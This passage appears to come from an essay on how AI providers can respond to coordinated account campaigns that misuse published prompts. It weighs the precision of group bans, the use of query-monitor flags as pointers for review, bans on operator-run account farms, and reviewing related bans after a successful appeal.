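A provider can be almost certain that a campaign exists without knowing which accounts belong to it. Suppose about ten accounts send a published prompt in an ordinary hour, and one hour 100 do. Chance can't explain the increase, so if nothing else has made the prompt more popular, about 90 of the accounts belong to a campaign. But the provider can't tell from the prompt alone which ones. Banning all 100 would have about 90% precision and would still remove about ten people who had read the prompt somewhere.

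Khilar sensibly calls the accounts that a query monitor flags "a pointer for review". A flag can justify watching the group or briefly slowing its requests. A ban should depend on evidence that links the particular account to the campaign and that innocent accounts rarely have, such as encrypted text that the provider issued to another account in the group.

When one operator creates 5,000 accounts with the same software and the same batch of virtual cards, investigating each one separately would give the operator weeks to collect data. Evidence about how the accounts were set up applies to all of them, and misconduct on one account is misconduct by the person who controls the rest. Banning them together is justified, with a quick appeal for anyone who bought access without knowing where it came from. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who control their own accounts. Someone who shared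 a few answers with a friend shouldn't lose access because the friend pooled them with a thousand others.

Closing a weakness for everybody, as OpenAI did, accuses nobody, but it doesn't help when the individual requests are ordinary mathematics or programming questions.

When a provider bans accounts as a group, a successful appeal by one user should also lead it to review the other bans. If one employee proves that the shared card behind her ban belongs to a legitimate employer, the same explanation probably clears the other 39 people on that card. A provider that restores only her account probably leaves 39 mistaken bans in place and reports only one reversal in its published figures.
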